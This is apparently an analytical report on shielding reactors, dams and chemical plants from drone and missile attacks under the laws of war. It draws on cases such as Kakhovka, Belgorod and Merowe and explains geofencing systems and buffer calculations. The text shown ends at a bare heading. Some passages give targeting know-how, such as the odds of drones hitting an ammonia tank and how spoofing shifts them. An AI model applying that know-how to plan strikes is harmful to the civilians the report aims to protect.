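The United States, Israel and Iran already have the means to forbid strikes within, for example, two kilometres of Bushehr or Barakah. A headquarters in each country could issue the order, and planning staffs could load the zone into their software. All three also have something to gain, because both plants sit on the same shallow sea, from which the Gulf states take most of their drinking water. A release from Bushehr would threaten Gulf states friendly to the United States, and a release from Barakah would threaten Iran's own coast. India and Pakistan keep their agreement not to attack each other's nuclear sites for a similar reason. The comparison with India and Pakistan is weaker for the United States, whose reactors are out of Iran's reach, and stronger for Israel,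 since Iran struck near the Israeli nuclear site at Dimona during the war, according to Gambrell and Magdy.

Diplomats have nobody to negotiate with when a militia launches drones from a truck and does not claim the attack. International humanitarian law binds armed groups whether or not they agree to it, and dozens of groups have also signed pledges against landmines with Geneva Call, a Swiss organisation that negotiates with them. But those groups wanted recognition, and whoever struck Barakah chose to stay anonymous.

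The remaining way to influence these militias is through the states that sponsor or host them. If Iran supplies the drones, it can refuse to supply them for attacks on reactors or keep the plant's coordinates out of the planning software, although a group with its own technicians could add them. Iraq can search for launch sites. These measures are not dependable, and a sponsor may prefer a proxy because the proxy can do what the sponsor's own forces are not allowed to do. The sponsor could then honour an agreement about reactors while letting a militia break it. A plant within range of such groups therefore needs its own defences.

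### Air defence next to a reactor

Article 56 allows weapons at a plant if they serve only to defend it. That would cover a short-range gun protecting Barakah but not a long-range battery that also shields air bases. Such a battery would put a military objective next to four reactors. Iran has not joined the Protocol, so the exemption would not stop it from treating either weapon as a target.

The UAE has bought American Patriot and THAAD systems and South Korean Cheongung missiles, and has hosted Israeli equipment. Which of these cover Barakah is not public. Patriot and THAAD crews train mainly against missiles and aircraft, and groups of cheap drones are a different problem. A defence with a 90% chance of stopping each drone would stop all of a group of three 73% of the time and all of a group of six 53% of the time. On 17 May, the UAE's defences stopped two of three drones.

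A Shahed covers three kilometres a minute and a ballistic missile far more, so systems such as Patriot have an automatic mode. Once the crew switches it on, software picks targets and fires unless somebody intervenes. In that mode a battery meets the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon. A battery guarding a fixed site is easier to control than most autonomous weapons because its operators know the terrain, can close the airspace and can limit its fire to certain directions and heights.

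The treaty's condition that guards fire only at aircraft attacking the plant is difficult to program. Software can project a drone's course and calculate how close it will pass. A drone five kilometres away, heading ten degrees to one side of the reactor, will miss it by about 870 metres. But if the radar has the heading wrong by up to five degrees, the drone could pass anywhere from 440 metres to 1.3 kilometres away, and a drone with a stored route may still turn. At two kilometres, the same error changes the projected miss distance by only about 170 metres, so the projection is much clearer, with 40 seconds left.

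Waiting that long means the wreckage, and perhaps a live warhead, falls closer to the plant. Debris from an Iranian drone damaged the Burj Al Arab hotel in Dubai early in the war, according to Michigan Public's *Satellite images provide view inside Iran at war* (2026). Over the desert around Barakah, the defenders can fire early at anything unidentified. In southern Ukraine, where many drones pass a plant on the way to other targets, defenders who fire early will shoot at drones that were not attacking it, and their guns may then lose their special protection.

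Firing early also raises the chance of hitting the wrong aircraft. In January 2020, hours after Iran had launched missiles at American forces in Iraq, an Iranian air defence crew shot down a Ukrainian airliner leaving Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. Iran's investigators said the crew had not realigned its radar after moving the launcher, so the airliner seemed to be approaching from another direction, and that the operator fired without authorisation. Canada and Ukraine considered this account incomplete. In March 2003 an American Patriot battery classified a British Tornado jet as an incoming missile and destroyed it, killing both crew. Neither human control nor automation rules out such mistakes, since an operator chose to fire in Tehran and the Patriot's software misidentified the Tornado. Filtering by height and speed would easily distinguish a cruising airliner from a Shahed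 drone, but not a helicopter or light aircraft bringing staff to a plant.

Ukraine defends its plants partly with gunfire, which IAEA staff have heard at the South Ukraine site. Ukrainian companies also make an automated machine-gun turret called Sky Sentinel and interceptor drones that can reach an attacker many kilometres away. It is not publicly known whether either guards a reactor. Gun crews at a plant also have to consider where their own shells will fall. Some automatic guns fire shells that explode in the air if they miss, so the pieces that fall are smaller.

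Barriers avoid the problem of identification. By December 2022 Russia was putting a cover over the spent-fuel casks at Zaporizhzhia, and Ukraine has built concrete and gravel-filled walls around transformers at many of its substations. The joint statement on Barakah calls for "enhanced physical protection" of this kind, and the strike showed that it must include electrical equipment outside the inner fence. Nets can stop a small quadcopter, but stopping a 50-kilogram warhead takes thick concrete. Operators can also bring in grid power by two well-separated routes and keep a spare transformer elsewhere on the site, so that one drone cannot disable both routes or both transformers.

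## Dams and chemical plants: Kakhovka, Belgorod, Merowe and the ammonia works

The IAEA keeps inspectors at Ukraine's reactors, but no international agency does so at dams or fertiliser plants. Evidence about attacks on them comes from the warring sides, satellite images, local news channels and a few long investigations by journalists. Attackers' aims differ from site to site. At Belgorod, and probably at Kakhovka, an army released water to hamper the enemy's troops. At Merowe in Sudan, drones hit the electrical equipment, not the dam wall. At the ammonia works, attackers want to stop production, and a gas cloud would be a side effect.

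### Kakhovka: an explosion inside an occupied dam

The Kakhovka Dam, on the Dnipro river in southern Ukraine, held back about 18 cubic kilometres of water. Russia had occupied the area for 15 months when the dam gave way early on 6 June 2023. Anaïs Maroonian, a doctoral researcher at the University of Geneva, sets out the early evidence in the Lieber Institute's *Ukraine Symposium* (2023). Residents heard a deafening explosion, the Norwegian company Norsar found a matching seismic signal from sensors in Romania, and American media reported that spy satellites had detected a blast at about the same time. Experts thought the dam would have been much harder to destroy from outside than from within. Truth Hounds, a Ukrainian group that documents war crimes, argues in *Detonation of the Kakhovka HPP* that a missile could not have done so much damage at once, and notes reports since October 2022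 that Russian forces had mined the dam.

The most likely cause of the Kakhovka dam's destruction is explosive charges placed inside it while it was under Russian control. No public evidence points to a drone. Russia blamed Ukraine. The main alternative explanation is an accident. Since February 2023 water had at times risen over the dam, and the Russian authorities had let the reservoir reach its highest level in 30 years. High water may have weakened the structure, but it does not explain the explosion.

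Truth Hounds also cites a Russian decree, issued a week before the collapse, that suspended until 2028 investigations of accidents caused by military operations in occupied territory. This is weak evidence of a plan to destroy the dam, because the decree was not specific to Kakhovka and a government at war had other reasons to issue it.

If Russia destroyed the Kakhovka dam, the likely purpose was to stop Ukrainian troops from crossing the lower Dnipro during their counter-offensive. Maroonian writes that the widened river made a pontoon bridge virtually impossible. But the flood also hurt Russia. Most of the submerged towns were on the bank it held, and the reservoir had supplied water to Crimea.

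The water covered about 600 square kilometres, according to the Associated Press investigation *AP concludes at least hundreds died in floods after Ukraine dam collapse*. Russia said that 59 people had drowned in the territory it controlled, but the investigation found that at least hundreds had died in the town of Oleshky alone. Health workers told its reporters, Kullab and Novikov, that the occupation authorities had hidden the toll by taking control of death certificates, and nobody has published a reliable total. An early United Nations count found that at least 16,000 people had lost their homes. Four canal systems that had irrigated southern Ukraine and Crimea lost their supply. The collapse also created a hazard upstream, at the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant. The reservoir had pressed against the outside of the dyke around the plant's cooling pond, and without that support the water inside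 could burst the dyke.

Article 56 binds both Russia and Ukraine, but lawyers dispute whether it covers an army that blows up a dam it already controls. Project Expedite Justice, a legal organisation, traces the dispute to the drafting. The ICRC's draft made it forbidden "to attack or destroy" such works, and the final text dropped "destroy". Some scholars conclude that an army may demolish any dam in its hands. Truth Hounds (2024) replies that the exemption is for a party's own dam, and that "own" means legal title, not just control. This fits the exemption's purpose of letting a country flood its own land to stop an invader. But "own" appears in commentaries and not in the article, so a court would still have to decide whether the demolition was an act of violence against the enemy.

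Maroonian avoids this problem by relying on Article 53 of the Fourth Geneva Convention, which forbids an occupier to destroy property unless military operations make that "absolutely necessary". Maroonian reads the exception as requiring a balance between military gain and civilian harm, and finds the harm far too great. Russia could reject the balancing test because Article 53 does not mention civilian harm, but it would then have to show that it had no other way to defend the river bank. That would be difficult, because its army could mine the bank and shell any crossing.

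An essay in Lawfare, an American online journal, argues that an intentional breach almost certainly also violated the rules protecting the environment and objects that civilians need to survive. Article 54, which protects those objects, prohibits destruction as well as attack, so the absence of "destruction" from Article 56 would not help the defence. But a prosecutor would have to prove that the purpose was to deprive people of water, and the apparent purpose was to stop an army.

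### Belgorod: a flood as a weapon

The Belgorod reservoir lies on the Siverskyi Donets river, about 13 kilometres inside Russia. It holds 76 million cubic metres, less than 0.5 per cent of what Kakhovka held. The river runs south through Vovchansk, a Ukrainian town where Russian units had crossed to the far bank. A dry summer had shrunk the river and made those units easier to supply.

Ukrainian forces hit the Belgorod Reservoir dam on 24 and 25 October 2025, according to the Russian water agency, quoted in The Moscow Times' *Ukraine Strikes Russian Dam, Triggering Emergency in Belgorod Region* (2025). Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone forces, said that one of his units had hit it, according to Tyshchenko's *Head of Ukraine's drone forces confirms strike on Belgorod Reservoir* (2025). Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Villages evacuated in Russia’s Belgorod region after Ukrainian missile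 strike damages dam* (2025) cites a Russian news channel that instead reported a strike by three American-supplied HIMARS missiles. Both accounts could be true, since there were strikes on two days. Brovdi did not say how the drones found the dam, but it is a fixed target and its position is on public maps.

The strikes damaged the outlet at the bottom of the dam and left both gates leaking, which lowered the reservoir by a metre, according to the water agency, cited in Meduza's *A big dam disaster* (2025). They did not breach the wall. Two people were reportedly injured. The regional governor offered shelter to people in three settlements and warned that a second strike could flood streets where about 1,000 people lived.

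Ukraine's 16th Army Corps said the water had flooded Russian trenches and practically cut off the units across the river. TWZ's *Ukrainian Attack On Russian Dam Impeding Moscow’s Logistics In The North* (2025) describes videos of flooded dugouts and vehicles stuck in mud, which support the claim of flooding better than the claim that units were cut off. It also quotes a Ukrainian journalist, Sergey Bratchuk, whose contacts at the front had seen no drop in Russian assaults or drone flights over two days. Russian authorities said repairs took five days, so any advantage was probably brief.

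A larger breach followed on 19 July 2026. BlackSeaNews (2026), relaying the Moscow Times and the local outlet Pepel, reports that a combined drone and missile attack broke about 35 metres of the spillway, or 6.3% of a dam more than 550 metres long. Meduza's *Russia’s Belgorod Reservoir dam damaged in suspected Ukrainian strike, satellite images show* (2026) gives 30 metres, but Gwara Media's *Attack drones hit dam in Belgorod oblast, Russia, cause floods* (2026) says that the dam collapsed "across its entire length".

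Water reached the beaches in the town of Shebekino, and people in the village of Bezlyudovka complained that streets were impassable. The region's natural resources minister said there was no flooding and no threat to the villages downstream, Rossiyskaya Gazeta (2026) reported. The satellite images cast doubt on the claim that there was no flooding. Two days after the strike, Ukraine had not claimed it.

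Article 56 applies here too, and a strike intended to cause a flood meets its condition that the attack "may cause" a release of water. The exception for military use does not seem to help Ukraine, because holding back a river is a dam's normal function. The legality of the strikes under Article 56 therefore depends on whether Ukraine should have foreseen severe civilian losses.

Ukraine could argue that the reservoir is small, the civilians at risk lived in a few streets, and the authorities had time to move them. Russia could answer that a complete breach at night, without warning, might have drowned many of those 1,000 people, and that the legality of an attack depends on what its planners could foresee, not on its outcome. The October strike, on gates and an outlet, is easier to defend than the July strike, which opened a gap nobody could close. By July, planners also knew from experience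 where the water would go.

If Article 56 does not apply, Ukraine still has to show that the dam was a military objective. It could argue that the dam kept the river low enough for Russia to supply its troops across it. American planners saw the Hwachon dam in much the same way in 1951. The argument is plausible, but it would make almost any dam upstream of a front line a military objective.

Russia has attacked the Pechenihy dam in Ukraine's Kharkiv region several times since 2025. The April 2026 attack blocked a road but flooded no settlements, Gwara Media reports. The ICRC gives a vital supply road along the top of a dam as an example of military use. Russia might therefore have a better case at Pechenihy than Ukraine has at Belgorod, but only if Ukrainian troops depended on the road and Russia could not cut it elsewhere. In February 2026 Ukrainian prosecutors charged two Russian generals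 over the 2022 destruction of another dam in the region, at the Oskil reservoir.

### Merowe: drones against the switchgear

Sudan's army has been fighting the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group, since April 2023. The Merowe Dam on the Nile, about 350 kilometres north of Khartoum, is in army-held territory near a military airport and a divisional headquarters. The army and the state electricity company blame the RSF for repeated drone attacks on the dam, and the RSF has not answered reporters' requests for comment. Arab News' *Power outages in Sudan after drone attack on major dam* covers the first two attacks in the table. Sudan Tribune's *Power outages hit Sudan areas after drone attack on Merowe Dam* (2025) covers the third, AFP's *RSF drone attacks target town in northern Sudan* (2025) the fourth, and Sudan Tribune's *Sudanese army says it intercepted drone attack on key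 dam* (2026) the fifth.

| Date | Reported attack | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | 16 drones | No casualties or significant damage |
| 13 January 2025 | Several one-way attack drones | Blackouts as far away as Port Sudan; unverified footage of burning electrical equipment |
| 5 April 2025 | Drones aimed at the dam and a nearby base | One transformer damaged; blackouts in Northern State and Omdurman |
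| 13 November 2025 | Drones aimed at the dam, the airport and the army headquarters | The army said it had intercepted them |
| 5 January 2026 | Drones aimed at the same three places | The army said it had shot down all of them |

These attacks caused harm downstream by cutting electricity to hospitals and water works, but none of them released water. Earlier power cuts that stopped water treatment have been linked to cholera in White Nile State, where people drank untreated river water, according to Sudan Tribune.

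Sudan came to depend even more on the Merowe dam in the autumn of 2026. Associated Press' *Sudan's power grid nears collapse as drone strikes blamed on RSF* (2026) reports that drones had targeted 15 substations since early October, by the count of the rights group Emergency Lawyers. On 28 October, drones shut down the country's largest thermal power station. An employee of the electricity company said that Merowe was now supplying more than 70% of Sudan's power. Merowe's own connection to the grid is fragile. A fire in August cut the dam off from the grid completely, and engineers had to wait for spare parts from abroad, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Merowe Dam Outage Brings Sudan’s Power Crisis Back Into Focus* (2026).

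The RSF has not explained the strikes. Institute for the Study of War's *Africa File, April 10, 2025* (2025) judged that the RSF's attacks in the north were probably meant to weaken the army's government and its military capabilities in Khartoum, which the RSF was then losing. If the army depended on the dam's electricity, an RSF lawyer could cite that aim to argue that the power station was a military objective. The lawyer would then have to show that the harm to the army justified cutting power to most of the country, including waterworks and hospitals.

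The war in Sudan is a civil war, so Protocol II applies instead of Protocol I. Sudan joined it in 2006, and the RSF controls enough territory for the protocol to apply. Article 15 prohibits breaching the Merowe dam if many civilians might die, however much the dam supports the army. But the article only prohibits attacks that may release the water, and a drone that burns a transformer is unlikely to do that.

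Tabqa showed how a loss of power can stop a dam's operators from opening the gates. At Merowe that danger would be greatest during the Nile's summer flood, but all five attacks in the table came between November and April. The ordinary rules govern attacks on the transformers and the nearby airport and headquarters.

Sudan's foreign ministry says the United Arab Emirates supplied the RSF's drones and they took off from Ethiopia. The UAE has repeatedly denied arming the RSF. Supplying a rebel group with drones does not by itself turn a civil war into an international one, but if a foreign army launched the drones, Protocol I could apply to those strikes. A ministry statement published by the state news agency (SUNA, *Sudan*, 2026) lists airports, water stations, hospitals and oil pipelines among the RSF's other targets.

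### Ammonia works in Russia, Ukraine and the Gulf

Ukrainian drones hit the Azot works at Novomoskovsk, south of Moscow, on 8 June 2025. The regional governor reported a short fire and two injuries. On 14 June they attacked the Azot works at Nevinnomyssk in southern Russia, where the governor reported falling debris and no casualties. Both plants belong to the fertiliser company EuroChem. Neither governor's first statement mentioned a toxic cloud, but this is only moderate evidence that no gas escaped, because Russian officials tend to play down damage from Ukrainian drones.

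Ukraine's General Staff said that the plants make ingredients for explosives. Factories turn ammonia into nitric acid, which makers of military explosives need. But the same plants also make fertiliser, so the attacker needs evidence that the particular works supplies the army. A unit that makes nitric acid for a shell-filling factory is a much stronger candidate for attack than one that makes urea for farms.

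Another possible justification is that fertiliser exports help to pay for the war. The United States accepts that objects which sustain an enemy's war effort economically can be military objectives. Most other states and the ICRC do not, because nearly every profitable factory pays taxes and could be attacked on the same reasoning.

The best-known ammonia release of the war occurred on 21 March 2022, when a tank leaked at the Sumykhimprom works outside the Ukrainian city of Sumy. Ukrainian officials blamed Russian shelling, and Russia accused Ukraine of staging the leak. The gas affected an area about 2.5 kilometres around the plant, but the wind carried it away from the city, and officials reported only one injury. A different wind would have carried the gas into a city of a quarter of a million people. In June 2023, ammonia also escaped from a pipeline in the Kharkiv region, which still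 contained the chemical although operators had shut it at the start of the invasion.

Drones and cruise missiles struck the Saudi oil-processing plant at Abqaiq in September 2019. Yemen's Houthi movement claimed the attack, while the United States and Saudi Arabia blamed Iran, which denied it. The plant strips hydrogen sulphide, a poisonous gas, from crude oil, so the strike could have caused a toxic release as well as a fire. Nobody died, but the attack briefly halved Saudi oil output.

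### Too many sites, and the wrong information about them

Fewer than 200 places in the world have a working nuclear power plant, so one person could check a list of them in an afternoon. The International Commission on Large Dams registers about 60,000 large dams. In the United States alone, the Environmental Protection Agency requires risk plans from roughly 12,000 sites that hold dangerous chemicals above set amounts. Many of these sites are outside the chemical industry. Cold stores and food plants use ammonia as a refrigerant, and water works may keep chlorine. On a satellite image, a cold store that uses ammonia can look like any other warehouse.

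Governments also have reasons to keep details of their chemical tanks private. A public register showing how much each tank holds would help an attacker who wanted to release a gas cloud, but an enemy trying to avoid a release could not consult a secret one. India and Pakistan avoid this problem for a few dozen nuclear sites by exchanging lists. A government listing thousands of chemical sites, however, could easily include an explosives works, and the other side would soon stop trusting the list.

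Even an accurate list is little guide to the danger on a given day. Fertiliser makers often fill their ammonia tanks over the winter and empty them when farmers start spreading, so the same tank may hold 20,000 tonnes in February and a tenth of that in May. Reservoir levels vary too, but anyone can estimate them from satellite images, whereas usually only the operators know how full a closed steel tank is.

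Some plants supply armies, so a state that put every chemical works off limits would give up lawful targets. It would lose much less by listing only the large tanks of ammonia and chlorine. There are far fewer of them, they don't move, and the big refrigerated ones are easy to recognise from above. An army could then forbid any aim point within a set distance of a listed tank and still attack the acid unit at the other end of the works. The rule would treat every listed tank as full, so nobody would need to know how much it held. The list would not cover small pressurised tanks or rail cars.

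### One proportionality assessment, step by step

In a hypothetical case, an ammonia works sells mostly fertiliser but also supplies nitric acid to an explosives factory. A town begins two kilometres to the east. The works has a refrigerated ammonia tank that is 40 metres across and stands 300 metres from the acid unit. A commander bound by Protocol I wants to send 20 one-way attack drones against the acid unit at night.

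1. **Target.** The commander has delivery records showing that the acid goes to the explosives factory. That makes the acid unit a military objective. It does not make the urea plant next door one.
2. **Military advantage.** Engineers expect the unit to be out of action for six weeks. The explosives factory has acid for two weeks, so it would lose about four weeks of production. If it could buy acid elsewhere within a week, it would lose nothing, and the attack would have almost no military value to weigh against any deaths.
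3. **Harm at the works.** Thirty people are on the night shift. Planners expect three of them to die. They remain civilians even though some of their product goes to the army.
4. **Harm from the tank.** Suppose the drones scatter around the aim point with a standard deviation of 150 metres in each direction. Each drone then has about a 0.12% chance of hitting the tank, and the 20 together have about 2.4%. Planners estimate that a ruptured tank would kill 400 people if the wind blew towards the town and five if it blew away. The expected toll from the gas is therefore about ten deaths with a bad wind and well under one with a good wind.
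5. **Precautions.** The commander can wait for a good wind, send fewer drones or choose another aim point. The rail yard that ships the acid is a kilometre from the tank, and ordinary scatter would almost never carry a drone that far. If wrecking the yard would delay the acid for about as long, Article 57 requires the attacker to prefer it.
6. **Comparison.** If only the acid unit will do, the commander has to weigh four weeks of lost explosives against about three expected deaths with a good wind, or 13 with a bad one.

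Most military lawyers would probably accept three deaths for a month's output of an important factory. Attacking in a bad wind is harder to justify, mainly because the attacker would lose so little by waiting a day or two. The average of 13 deaths is also misleading, because it reflects a one-in-40 chance of killing about 400 people. Some lawyers would give less weight to such an unlikely event, though Article 56 would probably forbid the attack if it covered chemical works.

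The 2.4% is also the least reliable number in the calculation, because it assumes that the drones miss independently of one another. If the defender spoofs satellite navigation, the whole group may shift in the same direction, and a shift of 300 metres towards the tank would put all 20 drones on top of it. A planner who knows that the area is spoofed should not rely on the scatter measured at a test range.

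The assessment can also be out of date by the time the drones arrive. At 180 kilometres an hour, a drone launched from 800 kilometres away takes about four and a half hours, long enough for the wind to turn towards the town. If the drones have no data link, nobody can call them back to fulfil the duty to cancel an attack that has become excessive. The commander therefore has to judge before launch how the wind may change, and allow for being wrong.

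## Geofences: stopping a drone at a line on a map

A geofence is software that compares a drone's position with a stored boundary and intervenes when the drone is about to cross it. It can work without a data link, so planners can use it to limit a drone that nobody can call back. A keep-out fence surrounds a place the drone must not enter, such as a reactor site, and a keep-in fence surrounds the only area where it may operate. Consumer drones, research aircraft and some missiles have had such limits for years, so there is some evidence of how well they work.

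### From a stored boundary to an override

The operator loads the boundary before take-off, usually as a polygon, which is a list of corner coordinates that the software joins into a closed shape, often with a minimum and maximum height. These lists take little storage. Twenty corners for each of the world's nuclear power plants come to fewer than 4,000 pairs of coordinates, and twenty for each of the 60,000 registered large dams would fit into about ten megabytes. Collecting accurate coordinates for that many dams would be much harder than storing them.

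During flight, the software needs a running estimate of the drone's position from a satellite receiver, inertial sensors, a camera or a combination of them. It then tests whether that point lies inside the polygon. One common method is to draw a straight line outwards from the drone, extending beyond the polygon, and count the edges it crosses. Each crossing leads from inside to outside or back again, and the line ends outside, so an odd count means that the drone is inside.

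This test only detects a drone that has already crossed the line. Yu and Scheidegger (2025), in *PCARNN–DCBF*, a paper on geofences for road vehicles, point out that a fence must predict a crossing to prevent it. The software therefore projects the vehicle's path from its current speed and heading, calculates the distance it needs to stop or turn, and acts when the remaining distance shrinks to that amount.

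Some geofences only warn the pilot, while others take control of the aircraft. A quadcopter can then hover or land, but a fixed-wing drone has to keep moving to stay in the air, so it must turn away or come down. An armed drone could also switch off its fuse, although the airframe and its fuel would still hit something. A drone that turns away needs somewhere to go next, such as a second target or an empty field.

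### DJI's block became a warning

DJI, the Chinese company that dominates the market for consumer drones, introduced its geofence in 2013. By 2015 the geofence kept DJI's drones out of the airspace around airports, prisons and power plants. Fortune (2015) reported that a November 2015 update added temporary zones, such as above a forest fire, and a "self-authorize" function for users with a legitimate reason to fly in a restricted area.

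On 13 January 2025 DJI replaced its no-fly zones in the United States with "Enhanced Warning Zones", drawn from Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) data, where the app alerts the pilot but does not prevent the flight (DJI, 2025). Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones* lists nuclear power plants among the places where flights had been blocked. DJI had begun making the same change in January 2024 in Britain and several European Union countries, starting with Belgium, Germany and France.

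DJI gave a reasonable case for the change. There were few drone rules when it built the fence, but regulators now publish their own zones and many drones broadcast an identity that the authorities can trace. The company also said that the operator bears the final responsibility, and that it had always meant the fence to stop people from entering restricted airspace by accident.

It is hard to tell how many flights the block prevented. Young, Dill and colleagues wrote *SAFEGUARD* when DJI's fence had been in use for several years. They note that the FAA was receiving more than 100 reports of inappropriate drone flights a month, and take this as a sign that drones need more reliable fences. But a sighting seldom identifies the drone's maker, so the reports may mostly concern drones that had no fence.

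For a reactor operator, the more important fact is how easily the company removed the protection. It needed only a software update, which each owner installed by pressing a button in the app.

### NASA's independent device

Most commercial geofences run on the same processor as the autopilot and use the same satellite receiver, so a single fault can disable both. In August 2010 a US Navy MQ-8 Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, stopped responding to commands during a test and entered protected airspace around Washington. Dill, Hayhurst and colleagues cite this incident in *UAS Autonomous Hazard Mitigation through Assured Compliance with Conformance Criteria* as an example of the failure that a geofence should contain.

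Engineers at NASA's Langley Research Center built Safeguard as a separate box with its own positioning equipment. It uses three boundaries. The hard boundary is the line the drone must never cross. The terminate boundary is set back from that line by the greatest distance the drone could still travel after losing power. The warning boundary is further back, by a factor that the operator chooses. Both distances grow as the drone speeds up. At the warning boundary, Safeguard signals the autopilot, which can turn the drone round. If the drone reaches the terminate boundary, Safeguard bypasses the autopilot and triggers a separate mechanism that cuts the motors, opens a parachute or forces a landing.

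The team also used formal verification, which means proving mathematically that an algorithm gives the right answer for every possible input. Dill and colleagues proved many of the core functions correct, including the one that checks whether a line crosses an edge, but not the complete counting method. The proofs also assume exact arithmetic, while the flight computer rounds its numbers. To check the effect of rounding, the team compared the code with the specification on 500 polygons with 200 test points each. Where the two disagreed, they checked that the point lay very close to an edge. The proofs don't cover whether the drone's measured position or the map is correct.

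In flight tests above the Langley campus, Safeguard raised no false alarms and missed no crossings. In one test, Young and colleagues sent an eight-rotor drone at eight metres a second towards a closed road junction. The drone turned back at the warning boundary three times. When they simulated an autopilot that did not respond to the warning, Safeguard forced the drone to land before it reached the junction.

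In *Safeguard with Autonomous Navigation Demonstration Technical Closeout Report*, Geuther, Glaab and colleagues (2020) let the device actually cut the power. They flew 48 times, for a total of four hours, and ended two of the flights with an explosive wire cutter. In the first of these, the drone surged upwards when the pilot switched to automatic flight, went into an emergency landing mode and drifted downwind towards the boundary. The safety pilot was still trying to regain control when Safeguard cut the motors. The drone fell from 39 metres and landed about 18 metres further on, inside the boundary. Because the emergency was unplanned, it is better evidence than a staged test. The fall carried the drone about six metres further than a simple calculation without wind or drag predicts, and the engineers concluded that one of their safety settings should have been twice as high. The second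 drone, which they deliberately flew at the boundary, also came down inside it, after travelling 15 metres.

Four hours is a short record for a safety device. For flights next to sensitive areas, FOCA's *How to apply for an operational authorization based on SORA*, guidance from Switzerland's aviation regulator, requires the chance of the drone leaving its permitted space to be below one in 10,000 per flight hour. Showing that by testing alone, with 95% confidence, would take about 30,000 hours without a failure. FOCA accepts an analysis of the design instead, and one common way to comply is a termination system that works independently of the autopilot, as Safeguard does. FOCA assumes that an ordinary commercial drone fails about once in 100 hours.

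NASA's engineers expected to shrink the device to about 230 grams, which is negligible on a 200-kilogram attack drone but noticeable on a quadcopter that lifts two kilograms. None of the tests involved hostile jamming, and the drones flew at less than a fifth of the speed of a Geran-2.

### Weapons with a search area

Brimstone, a British missile that aircraft fire at armoured vehicles, has a limit on where it may attack, as distinct from where it may fly. According to CSIS, in one mode it searches a designated "kill box" with a small radar and strikes vehicles it finds there. Mulholland (2006), in *The Royal Air Force’s New Precision Strike Weapon*, says that before launch the missile needs the target position, the points where its search starts and stops, and the point where it destroys itself. Army Technology describes the delayed start as a way to limit collateral damage. A missile could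 fly over a chemical works without looking for a target, then begin its search on the far side.

In service trials the Royal Air Force fired 22 Brimstones and scored 21 hits. This hit rate measures how well the missile strikes the targets it finds, but the briefing does not report whether any missile searched outside its box or what happened to the one that missed. CSIS reports a hit rate of over 98% in Libya in 2011, but by then the air force also had a laser-guided version that let the crew pick out the individual vehicle.

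Loitering munitions, which circle over an area until a target appears, can have a search area too. One of the oldest is the Israeli Harpy, which has hunted enemy radars since the early 1990s. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* adds that such weapons are sometimes limited by procedure rather than by their design. The Altius drone, made by the American company Anduril, could plausibly run a whole mission alone, but its operator reportedly approves each strike. A change of orders could end that restriction overnight, and an enemy could not see the change.

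The US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to complete their engagements within a timeframe and geographic area "consistent with commander and operator intentions". A weapon that cannot do so must end the engagement or get input from an operator. Scharre (2023), of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, notes that the previous version limited only time, and reads the new one as ruling out weapons without bounds in time and geography. In mid-2026 the White House ordered the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days.

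A search area limits where a weapon may attack, but not what it may attack there. Just Security gives the example of a brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a particular tank formation, which scatters before the swarm arrives. The drones could then strike vehicles that the commander never had in mind without leaving their search area. Near a fertiliser plant, the software might also mistake a tanker lorry for a fuel truck, so a planner would have to end the search area well short of the plant.

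### How wide the margin has to be

The width of the margin depends mainly on how fast the drone flies and how tightly it can turn. FOCA's method for civil drones adds up the error in the drone's position, the distance it covers before it reacts, and the room it needs for the turn. An armed drone also needs an allowance for its warhead:

buffer = position error + speed × reaction time + turn radius + radius of the warhead's effects

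A drone's turn radius is its speed squared, divided by the product of *g* (9.81 metres per second squared, the acceleration of gravity) and the tangent of its bank angle. A drone flying straight at a fence moves forward by one turn radius before it is flying parallel to the fence, so it must start turning at least that far from the line.

A drone flying at 50 metres a second, the cruising speed of a Geran-2, and banking at 30 degrees, the steepest angle FOCA's method allows for fixed-wing drones, has a turn radius of 2,500 / (9.81 × 0.577), or about 441 metres. With a reaction time of one second, it travels 50 metres before it starts to turn. If its satellite position is accurate to 10 metres and the warhead needs another 100 metres, the buffer is 10 + 50 + 441 + 100, or about 600 metres. If the drone has drifted 300 metres after jamming, that figure replaces the 10 metres and the buffer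 is about 890 metres.

| Case | Position error (m) | Reaction (m) | Turn (m) | Warhead (m) | Buffer (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m/s, good satellite position | 10 | 50 | 441 | 100 | about 600 |
| 50 m/s, 300 m of drift | 300 | 50 | 441 | 100 | about 890 |
| 50 m/s, 1.8 km of drift | 1,800 | 50 | 441 | 100 | about 2,390 |
| 25 m/s, good satellite position | 10 | 25 | 110 | 100 | about 245 |
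| 100 m/s, good satellite position | 10 | 100 | 1,766 | 100 | about 1,980 |

Speed matters most, because doubling it makes the turn four times as wide. FOCA also suggests a quicker method, which is to allow a margin of ten seconds' flight. At 50 metres a second that is 500 metres, almost exactly what its detailed method gives without a warhead.

Several of these figures are optimistic. A tailwind of ten metres a second would carry the drone about 150 metres further during the turn. Some fragments from a 50-kilogram warhead fly well beyond 100 metres, so a planner worried about transformers or people in the open would allow a wider margin.

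Drift is the hardest part of the buffer to set in advance, because it grows with time. A drone that drifts 1.8 kilometres in ten minutes without a satellite signal is 300 metres off after about four minutes. A fixed buffer of 890 metres would be needlessly wide for a drone with a good signal and too narrow for one that had crossed a broad jammed area. The software could instead widen the buffer for every second since the drone last had a reliable position.

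A wider buffer puts more targets off limits to the attacker. A 600-metre buffer around a plant that fits in a circle one kilometre in radius closes about eight square kilometres to attack, and a 2.4-kilometre buffer closes about 36. The difference hardly matters in open desert, but near the front at Enerhodar the larger area would protect many military positions.

Cutting a winged drone's power is a poor substitute for turning it, because the drone may keep gliding. FOCA distinguishes aircraft that can still glide from those whose controls lock so that they cannot. For the second group, its rule of thumb is a buffer about as wide as the aircraft's altitude. A drone that loses its engine at 1,000 metres and glides eight metres for every metre it drops could travel eight kilometres, compared with about one if its controls lock. NASA's small multi-rotor drones fell within 18 metres because they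 had almost nothing to glide on.

### Where a fence fails

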